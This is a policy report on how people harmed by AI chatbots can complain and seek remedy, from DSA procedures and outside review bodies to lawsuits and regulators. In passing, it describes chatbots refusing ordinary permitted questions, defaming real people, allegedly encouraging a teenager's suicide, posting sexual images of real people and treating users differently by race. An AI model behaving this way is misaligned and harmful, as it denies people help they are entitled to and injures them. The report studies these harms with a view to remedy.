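People whose post a platform removed, or whose report it rejected, have at least six months to make an internal complaint. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and software may not make them alone.

For the last step, the user can choose any body that a national regulator has certified for the subject. She pays little or nothing, and if she wins, the platform pays the fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. It must be financially independent of the platforms, and its members' pay cannot depend on who wins. These rules resemble OHCHR's safeguards, but the body's decisions do not bind the platform.

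### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On 31 August 2026 the EU classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The classification gives nobody a new right to contest an answer or a refusal, because the right to an internal complaint and an outside review applies to decisions by online platforms, which the Digital Services Act defines separately from search engines.

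The European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web for users. ChatGPT already had the duties that apply to search engines of any size. The designation adds duties to assess and reduce the risks the service creates for society, including risks to fundamental rights.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the deadline as the end of November. The Commission's date is correct, because the Act allows four months after the company is notified.

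Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, conclude that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function but leaves the status of the ordinary chat function unsettled. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. Even then, OpenAI would only have to study the risks of wrongful refusals in general, not reconsider any particular refusal.

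*Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper by two researchers at The Future Society, proposes treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because it offers custom applications. This would matter to complainants because all four steps would apply to any part of ChatGPT that counts as a platform. OpenAI already accepts that some of its services have platform duties, and it offers internal complaints under Article 20 for what it calls "certain moderation decisions".

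### Which complaints the Act covers

Suppose the teacher lives in Lyon. If a parent reads the false accusation in a private chat, the teacher has no web address to put in a notice. If the parent publishes the chat at a web address, the teacher can send OpenAI a notice, and OpenAI must tell him its decision. If the accusation comes from instructions that somebody wrote into a public GPT, he has a good argument that OpenAI is acting as a platform, which would let him go to an outside body if OpenAI rejects his notice.

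Users banned by OpenAI have a fairly strong claim to an explanation. ChatGPT stores their conversations and files, which looks like hosting, and Article 17 covers suspended accounts. OpenAI told rvarella, the forum user whose appeal failed, that it could give no more information. A user in the EU could reply that a hosting service must state the facts and the rule behind its decision. She would have a right to an outside review only if the ban also counted as a platform's decision.

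Article 17 is much harder to apply to a refusal. It also covers a company that suspends its service "in whole or in part" because information from the user breaks its terms. A prompt is information from the user, so she could argue that refusing to answer it suspends part of the service. But "suspends" suggests cutting someone off for a time, not declining one request. The model may also have refused because of what it would have had to write, and that text would have come from OpenAI rather than from her. If her argument succeeded, she would get a statement of reasons, but still no appeal unless ChatGPT were a platform.

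Article 14 may be more useful against a bad refusal rule. It requires every service covered by the Act, including search engines, to enforce its restrictions on users' information proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. If ChatGPT refused all questions about abortion law, a regulator could ask whether the rule met that standard. However, Article 14 gives individual users no procedure for getting a refusal reversed.

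People harmed by Grok's posts on X have more recourse because X is a social network. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source as saying that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is. A woman in Spain who finds that Grok has posted a sexual picture of her can report it to X, and if X leaves it up, she can complain and then go to an outside body. She probably can't use this process if someone makes the same picture in Grok's own app and never posts it.

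The designation could still help complainants indirectly. OpenAI will have to publish its terms in the official language of every EU country where it offers the service, with a short summary that includes the available remedies. The pensioner in Porto could then read in Portuguese how to complain, although OpenAI could answer him in English.

OpenAI will also face independent audits. The accounting firm KPMG compared the 2024/2025 audits of services already under these rules. In 43 per cent of them, auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the company promptly told people its decision on their notices and how to challenge it. CCDH tested much the same thing when it sent OpenAI 20 reports and got one response, but an auditor could check thousands of notices.

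Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks. A researcher might request figures on how often ChatGPT refuses health questions in Maltese compared with English, for example.

### How outside review has worked on social media

There is not yet much experience of outside review for chatbots, so social media offers the nearest evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers the year to March 2026. The centre is one of the certified outside bodies and handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made more than 10,200 decisions:

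| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| The platform supplied no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

When the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of cases. Including default decisions, users won 88 per cent of the time, but that figure is misleading because nobody outside the platform has judged whether it was right in the default cases.

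A default win may also have little effect. The centre's decisions are not binding, and it still lacks consistent information about whether platforms carry them out. It made more than 1,000 decisions about posts reported by three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and knew of only a handful that platforms had acted on.

Some people did get what they wanted. A Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of a nude photograph that he had blurred in line with the rules. The centre recommended restoring it for adults, and Facebook did so about three months after he submitted the dispute. Another case concerned a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to describe Russian missile launches. The centre found that it broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but TikTok had not removed it by mid-April.

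Results were worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find it. In the cases the centre could review, it disagreed with the platform only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for removed posts and 63 per cent for posts the platform had left up. Many of the suspended users who won by default might therefore have lost if the centre had been able to review the content.

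An outside reviewer of AI complaints would face the same problem unless developers had to supply evidence. A user who contests a refusal can send the reviewer her conversation, though a banned user may no longer be able to open hers. The teacher has no conversation to send, so his case would depend entirely on the company's cooperation.

The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision. That delay may be acceptable in a dispute over a photograph, but in an emergency, outside review could only happen afterwards, to decide whether the rule should change.

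Cost is a weaker objection to outside review than it might seem, because few disputes get that far. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles figures from the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Those platforms recorded 14,989 disputes sent to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. If the same proportion applied to the 1.2 million weekly refusal appeals imagined earlier, an outside body would receive about 400 a week, slightly fewer than Appeals Centre Europe already receives. The number could be much higher if companies publicised the option, and the centre complains that platforms do not.

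### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Maynard found that the platforms reversed their decisions, at least partly, in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million internal complaints for which they reported an outcome. This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection to self-review, since companies evidently do rule against themselves. But the rates varied enormously:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
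|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not reported |

The people who complain are not a random sample of the people a company has made decisions about, so Maynard is wrong to call the reversal rate the closest thing available to a "self-graded error rate".

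Suppose a company makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 50,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. If 10 per cent of the people it treated wrongly complain, and 1 per cent of the people it treated correctly also complain, it receives 5,000 justified complaints and 9,500 unjustified ones. If its reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse 5,000 of the 14,500 decisions they review, or 34 per cent.

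Now suppose the company introduces a one-click complaint button, and five in 100 of the people it treated correctly start to complain. It receives 47,500 unjustified complaints, and the reversal rate falls to less than 10 per cent, although its original decisions are no better. In general, if *e* is the error rate, *a* the share of wrongly treated people who complain and *b* the share of correctly treated people who do, then with perfect reviewers

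reversal rate = *ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*].

Real reviewers also make mistakes. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that many people file hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers rarely change anything. YouTube also recorded 1,516,915 suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. That is consistent with many complaints being hopeless, but careless reviewers could also dismiss good complaints as unfounded. A shop like SHEIN might reverse many decisions because sellers send in a missing document, so the original decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

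The outside bodies' results have the same weakness. The three campaigning organisations, which choose posts they expect to break the rules, brought more than a third of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content. Maynard also reports that users prevailed in 85.5 per cent of the disputes that outside bodies decided. If other bodies issued default decisions about as often as Appeals Centre Europe did, platforms lost many of those disputes because they failed to supply evidence.

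If a developer published a 40 per cent reversal rate for refusals, it would therefore show that it sometimes reverses its decisions, which is useful to know when deciding whether to complain. The figure would not mean that 40 per cent of all its refusals were wrong. Estimating that error rate would require the random samples described earlier.

### What developers publish about complaints

The Act requires most of the services it covers to report each year how many complaints they received, how they decided them, the median time they took to decide and how many decisions they reversed. They must also give indicators of how accurate their automated moderation tools are.

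OpenAI has published reports for 2024 and 2025. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The letter explains the method but leaves the median times and the totals for notices, complaints and reversals to separate spreadsheets. It states that OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the Act in 2025 to remove illegal content or to provide information about users.

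OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that in the first half of 2026 the company received 794 government requests for user data and made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. But for complaints in the EU, the page only links to the yearly reports. A parent or a banned user should not have to download a spreadsheet to find out how often complaints succeed.

The method described in the cover letter also makes some figures hard to interpret. OpenAI counts notices by the category the sender chose, even if its staff later decided the problem was something else. It records warnings as suspensions of service. When a category covers several kinds of harm, OpenAI takes the median time for each kind and then the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each kind received.

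This can hide long delays. Suppose a category contains two kinds of harm, one with 1,000 reports and a median time of 100 hours, and the other with ten reports and a median of two hours. OpenAI's method gives 51 hours for the whole category, although a typical report took about 100.

Even complete figures under the Act might leave out refusals. The Act defines content moderation as action against information that users provide, so it may cover a filter that blocks a prompt but not one that blocks the model's answer. Anthropic's transparency hub counts banned accounts and appeals against those bans, but does not cover people who only had a request refused. No major developer appears to publish how many refusals users contest, or how many people report false statements about themselves and get them corrected.

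A useful report on complaints would fit on one page. Besides the figures OHCHR recommends, the company could publish how long the slowest tenth of complaints took. It should separate users' complaints from those of third parties, and break the figures down by language where the numbers are large enough to protect people's privacy. It could also describe a few decisions that led it to change a rule or a model, since readers would learn more from these than from the totals.

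### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review some of its decisions about users' posts. Meta funds the board through a separate trust and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are not binding. The board has considered AI-generated pictures that users posted, including sexual images of female public figures.

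Meta does not appear to have extended the board's powers to its chatbot, Meta AI. A user can therefore ask the board to review Facebook's decision about an AI-generated picture in a post, but not the chatbot's refusal to answer her question.

A similar board for chatbots could hear only a tiny fraction of complaints, so it should choose cases about rules that affect many people. It could decide, for example, whether a developer may exclude unaffiliated scientists from its biology programme. The developer should have to follow the ruling or explain publicly why following it would be dangerous. Several developers could share one board, which would then depend less on any single company's money and would suit small companies that cannot afford their own.

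### Whether developers asked the people affected

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published any account of consulting affected people when they designed their complaint channels, though they may have consulted them privately. Anthropic asked outside experts what the model should refuse when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter, but that consultation did not cover how people could complain about refusals.

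This problem is also unsolved on social media. Platforms, outside review bodies, national regulators and the Commission are discussing standards to make out-of-court review work better. Appeals Centre Europe's list of participants does not include users or the organisations that represent them, although the centre promises to press for improvements on users' behalf. Platforms can also be slow to act on reviewers' requests. In July 2025 a network of review bodies asked TikTok to make it easier for people to find out about them. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not reply when the network followed up in December.

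AI developers could easily find people to consult among those who have already tried to complain, even if they object that almost anyone in the world could be harmed by a model. OpenAI could invite the biologists who described their blocked questions on its forum. xAI could approach groups that support victims of sexual image abuse, and pay them for their time. Google could ask teenagers, with their parents' agreement, how they would report a fake picture, since its likeness complaint process excludes them.

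These people should see the procedure before the company builds it, while it is still cheap to change.

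## Company complaints procedures alongside courts and regulators

Even a well-designed complaints procedure can do harm if people use it in place of a court. A court can order a company to pay, and a published ruling helps later victims understand their rights. A private settlement may help only the person who signs it. AI developers therefore need to know whether a company's procedure adds to public remedies or replaces them.

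### The case for private remedy and the case against it

Even in the United States, courts process only about 10 per cent of grievances, according to a figure cited in *The Wild West of Company-Level Grievance Mechanisms* (Laplante, 2023). If the teacher from the earlier examples lost £3,000 in tuition fees because a chatbot called him a thief, a lawyer might cost him more than he could win. A company can hear his complaint free of charge and settle it in weeks. It can also hear complaints that no law covers, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer a harmless question.

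The objection is that a company facing a serious claim has good reasons to prefer its own procedure. It can keep the facts private and avoid a ruling that other victims could use. It can also offer the victim less than a court would award, on condition that she gives up her right to sue.

Laplante argues that a state cannot delegate to companies its treaty duty to provide a remedy without supervising how they carry it out. When she wrote, she knew of no state that actively checked company procedures against the UN's effectiveness criteria.

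Defenders of company procedures can reply that some countries have no effective courts, so closing the procedures would leave people there without a remedy. Laplante accepts this. She wants states to oversee the procedures, and thinks the UN intended them mainly for minor disputes.

### A six-year study of company procedures

Laplante's research project, which began in 2016, had reviewed 559 companies in 24 industries by December 2022. Most were multinationals, and the project concentrated on companies that had published a human rights policy. It sorted them by what their websites offered:

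| What the company offered | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published procedure open to anyone affected, with mediation or dialogue | 7 | 1% |
| A published procedure open to anyone affected | 65 | 12% |
| An ethics hotline, or a mechanism without published details | 434 | 78% |
| Nothing identifiable | 53 | 9% |

About nine in ten companies had some kind of complaints channel, but for most it may have been only a hotline. Only 54 said explicitly that they accepted human rights complaints. Of the seven companies in the top group, only three had published anything about the types of reparation they might offer or had given.

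These figures probably overstate how well businesses as a whole perform, since most companies have no human rights policy. The researchers read websites but did not interview anyone who had complained, so they could not tell whether the procedures worked. On that question, Laplante cites a 2020 benchmark of large companies in which victims received a remedy that satisfied them in 4 per cent of 225 serious allegations.

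None of this shows that company procedures take cases away from courts. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to know what the complainants would have done without those procedures. Better evidence comes from a gold mine in Papua New Guinea.

### The remedy programme at Porgera

For years, security guards at the Porgera mine beat local people and raped women. The Canadian company Barrick Gold was the mine's majority owner from 2006 to 2015. In 2012, after long pressure from local and international groups, Barrick launched a programme for women whom the mine's employees had sexually assaulted.

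Barrick Gold has said that women could bring claims confidentially and without proof, and that the programme did not consider the claims' legal merits. According to Laplante, the programme had found 137 women eligible by June 2015 and settled with 119 of them. The typical package included a "business grant" of 15,000 kina, then about $5,600, along with medical costs, counselling, training and school fees. EarthRights International, which represented some of the women, valued the whole package at 21,320 kina, or about $8,200.

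In return, each woman signed a waiver. She agreed not to bring a civil case or claim for compensation over the assault, in any country, against Barrick, the mine or the association running the programme. An earlier draft would have stopped her from taking part in "any legal action" against them. Barrick narrowed the waiver in 2013 to leave criminal cases open, and she could still sue the guard. The agreement acknowledged the assault and expressed regret, but Barrick admitted no liability.

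Some women refused the programme's packages. *Righting Wrongs?* (Knuckey and Giannini, 2015) reports that 11 women found lawyers through an American human rights group and received confidential settlements, believed to be about ten times as large as the packages. Laplante puts the number who refused at 14. After the settlements, Barrick offered each woman in the programme another 30,000 kina.

Laplante says this reportedly gave them as much as the women who had hired lawyers, while Knuckey and Giannini say they still received far less. On EarthRights' valuation, the extra money raised a typical package to 51,320 kina. If the women with lawyers received roughly "ten times" the original package, or 213,200 kina, the women in the programme ended up with about a quarter as much. Outsiders cannot check this because the larger settlements are secret.

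Knuckey and Giannini led a team from the human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard that conducted more than 130 interviews about the mine and the programme. They credited Barrick with giving many women a remedy they would probably never have got from the country's weak courts. But they found that Barrick had hardly consulted survivors about the programme's design, and that the programme excluded people whom guards had beaten but not sexually assaulted. The programme paid for the women's legal adviser, who worked in its office. Many women did not know of any alternative and felt they had to sign the waivers, which the clinics asked Barrick to cancel.

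The consultancy Enodo Rights viewed the compensation more favourably, calling the remedies "equitable, even generous, under international law" in the *Executive Summary* (2016) of its review. Barrick paid for the research, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Enodo Rights releases assessment of Barrick Gold’s Porgera Remedy Framework*, though Enodo intended its review to be independent. EarthRights International criticised parts of the review but praised its author's diligence and its survey of 62 women who had used the programme.

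Enodo also found that the programme had not adequately protected the women and that they had not understood it. The two reviews reach different conclusions about whether the packages were fair, but both found the process inadequate. That is a serious problem for the waivers, because a woman who does not understand the process cannot make an informed decision to give up her right to sue.

The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) considered the waiver in its July 2013 opinion, *Allegations regarding the Porgera Joint Venture remedy framework*, without investigating on the ground and before the programme had finally settled any claims. It concluded that a company should, as far as possible, impose no waiver on someone who settles through its procedure. International standards do not forbid waivers outright, but if a company insists on one to make the settlement final, the waiver should be as narrow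 as possible and should never block a criminal case.

OHCHR drew partly on guidance for government programmes that compensate victims after a war, some of which also bar later claims. Laplante considers this a poor comparison because governments run those programmes and human rights courts can review them, while no equivalent body could review Barrick's programme.

Porgera partly supports both sides of the argument. The programme added a remedy for women who would never have found a lawyer, but it may have left those who could have found one with a much worse settlement than they would otherwise have received, and they had no way of knowing this when they signed.

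### What carries over to AI developers

The lesson about waivers also applies to AI developers. A developer that pays the teacher £3,000 can reasonably ask him not to claim that sum again in court, but it should not ask him to give up claims for losses he has yet to discover or to stay silent about what the chatbot said. For any large settlement, the developer should pay for an independent lawyer of the complainant's choice.

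The gap between the two groups of women also suggests that a developer should publish what it pays for each type of harm, without naming the recipients. A complainant could then see whether people with lawyers were getting ten times as much.

The programme at Porgera relied on word of mouth to protect women from their families and neighbours, so many potential claimants never received accurate information. A developer can advertise its complaint form to everyone and still keep each complaint confidential, because nobody has to be seen visiting an office to complain.

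Other parts of the case do not apply to AI. The women of Porgera lived around one mine and, unlike many people harmed by AI outputs, generally knew who was responsible. Barrick's employees committed violent crimes, whereas most complaints about chatbots will concern something much less serious. Many of the people complaining also live in countries with working courts and regulators, so a developer's own procedure has to be worth using alongside these, rather than just better than nothing.

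### *Walters v. OpenAI*

One of the first American court rulings on a chatbot's false statement about a real person favoured the chatbot's maker, OpenAI. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun rights foundation. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled against him without a trial.

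The court gave three reasons, each of them enough to defeat the claim:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about its limits, and he quickly established that the accusation was false and never published it.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had no evidence that it had been less careful than a reasonable company would be, and as a public figure he had to prove something worse than carelessness.
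- He had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and Georgia law ruled out punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The teacher would have a better case on all three points. The parent believed what she read and moved her son to another class. The teacher is a private person, so in most American states he would need to prove only carelessness. He may also have lost income. The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind judges elsewhere.

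The third reason also partly addresses the fear that company procedures displace courts. If Walters had asked for a correction through a complaints procedure, he would have removed one obstacle to his lawsuit. A company that ignored such a request would also find it harder to claim later that it had been careful.

In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) argues that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. He would give warnings much less weight than the Georgia court did, arguing that a carmaker could not escape blame by announcing that its brakes sometimes fail. He also cites a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of models' answers to medical questions in 2025 carried a warning.

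His rule is simple and would help people like the hospital patient who took ibuprofen. It is less clear whether it would have helped Walters. A human researcher might not have been liable either for telling Riehl the same story, with the same warnings, if Riehl did not believe it.

### The Character.AI settlement

The mother of Sewell Setzer III got further in court than Walters did. Her son, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. She sued Character.AI and Google in 2024. The companies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit, but a judge let it go forward in May 2025. Both companies settled in January 2026, The Indian Express reported, without giving the terms. Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, says it played no part in developing the company's products.

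The settlement ended the case before a court decided whether the chatbot was defective or whether Google shared the blame. Other parents still don't know what they would have to prove. Lawsuits often end this way, so it would be unfair to compare a company's private procedure with the courts as if every case produced a public judgment.

Still, the lawsuit made public the mother's allegations and the judge's decision on free speech, which other families' lawyers can cite. If she had settled through a company complaint form, the public might have learned nothing. A developer that receives a complaint about a death should therefore tell the family at once that they can go to court.

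### Complaints to public bodies

People who cannot afford to sue may be able to complain to a public body, but public bodies differ greatly in what they can do for an individual.

Data protection regulators offer one of the better routes for someone like the teacher. Under the GDPR, he can complain free of charge that a company holds or produces false information about him, and the regulator can order a correction. If the regulator does not update him on the complaint's progress within three months, he can take it to court. He can also sue the company for compensation. The process may still be slow, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint shows. The law covers only personal data, so the patient who received dangerous advice could not use it to complain that the advice was wrong.

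The EU's AI Act offers limited help. Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act to complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a remedy or compensation. A false statement about the teacher does not by itself break the Act, so he would have to identify a duty that the company had failed to meet, while knowing little about how it built or tested the model.

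The Act has different rules for complaints about the developers of general-purpose models, whom the EU's AI Office supervises. Under Article 89, only companies that build products on those models have a formal right to complain to the Office. In the hospital example, the vendor would have that right, but the patient who was bleeding would not.

People can complain about a company under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies even if no law has been broken. Each government that has signed up to the guidelines must run a national contact point, which offers to mediate between the company and the people complaining. Laplante describes a complaint about ANZ, an Australian bank that had financed a sugar plantation in Cambodia. The complaint alleged that the project had forced 681 families off their land. Australia's contact point recommended that the bank set up a grievance procedure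 and publish its outcomes.

A contact point could ask a developer to explain how it handles complaints from people who have never used its model, but it cannot force the company to take part or to pay anyone. The process suits an organisation with a complaint about a company's general conduct better than a person who needs a picture taken down quickly.

In the United States, people can complain to the Federal Trade Commission. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported on about 200 complaints in the agency's database against big AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In one, a grieving parent said ChatGPT had joked about sexually assaulting a child during a conversation about their son's death. Another accused Grok of spreading an antisemitic libel. Several were about poor service, and a few people had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency businesses. FedScoop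 could not verify any of the claims.

The agency uses complaints to decide what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud, but it does not respond to each one. The grieving parent may therefore have helped start an investigation without ever hearing about it. Two hundred complaints is a tiny number for products with hundreds of millions of users.

In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a website where Americans could report their experiences with AI to their state's attorney general, who enforces consumer protection law. Ideally all 50 states would share it. Staff would screen out fake reports and keep personal details out of anything they published. Frazier would also invite reports of good and neutral experiences, because people with complaints are not typical users.

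The hotline would collect information without settling anyone's case. With the person's consent, the website could easily also forward a report of continuing harm to the developer and record whether the developer replied. State officials would then learn which companies ignored complaints, and the person might get an answer.

### Refusals and the law

None of these court cases involves a model that wrongly refused to help someone. The closest complaint FedScoop published came from a ChatGPT user who accused OpenAI of "dilution of responses" and of cutting off conversations. A Claude subscriber complained of "silent cutoffs", but was mainly unhappy about usage limits and had received no reply from customer support.

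A user who sued over a refusal would struggle to show that the company had broken a contract, because developers do not promise to answer every question. She would also have to prove that a proper answer would have prevented her loss, and in most cases the loss would be too small to interest a lawyer. A privacy regulator could do little, since a refusal to discuss medicine, for example, need not involve false information about her.

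Discrimination claims are more promising. If a chatbot gave worse answers to people who said they were Black, as Gemma did in Haq and Saldías's experiment, a court might apply laws that forbid businesses from treating customers differently because of their race.

For most refusals, therefore, a company procedure would displace almost no other route to remedy. If OpenAI or Anthropic won't hear the complaint, probably nobody will. The objection to private remedy is strongest for a death or a sexual assault, where courts have the most to offer, and weakest for cases like a nurse whose question about a drug dose is blocked by a filter.

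### What users give up when they sign up

The women at Porgera gave up their right to sue in exchange for a payment after they had been harmed, whereas chatbot users may give up some of their rights when they create an account, before any harm occurs.

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for people in the United States required most disputes to go to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Users first had to spend 60 days trying to settle the dispute with OpenAI. They could not join a class action, a lawsuit that one person brings on behalf of many. They could opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, though few people read the terms that early. They could also still go to small claims court. OpenAI's separate terms for Europe did not require arbitration.

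The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is at most $240. Anthropic's consumer terms from 2025 sent disputes to San Francisco courts instead of arbitration, but they also capped the company's liability. Judges in many places refuse to enforce such a cap after a death or serious injury.

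Strictly speaking, these terms do not conflict with the UN's advice against using grievance mechanisms to keep people out of court, because a user accepts them in order to use the chatbot and they apply whether or not she ever complains. But the result for her is much the same, since if the company rejects her complaint, she may find that she has already agreed not to take it to court.

Judged by OHCHR's advice on waivers, OpenAI's terms are better than Barrick's agreement in that users keep their claims and can have an outside arbitrator decide them, whereas women who signed at Porgera had no civil claim left against the company. They are worse in that they covered almost any dispute, including ones neither side could yet imagine, and users got no legal advice before clicking "agree". OHCHR was considering a narrow waiver at the end of a process, covering a known harm for which the company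 had offered a remedy.

OpenAI has a fair argument for arbitration, which can be quicker than going to court and inexpensive for the user. OpenAI could keep these advantages by letting users choose arbitration after a dispute arises.

The ban on class actions does more damage, because the harm to each person is often small. Suppose a faulty filter deprives 10,000 subscribers of $30 worth of service each. Their losses total $300,000, but hardly any would go through arbitration for $30. A developer that bars subscribers from suing together should at least let them complain together, and pay all of them if the complaint succeeds.

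Someone who never signed up, like the teacher, has not agreed to OpenAI's terms, so those terms generally cannot require him to go to arbitration or limit what he may claim. That could change if he opens an account to check what ChatGPT says about him. A developer that wants people to report false statements should make clear that they will keep the right to sue if they do so, even if they create an account to make the report.
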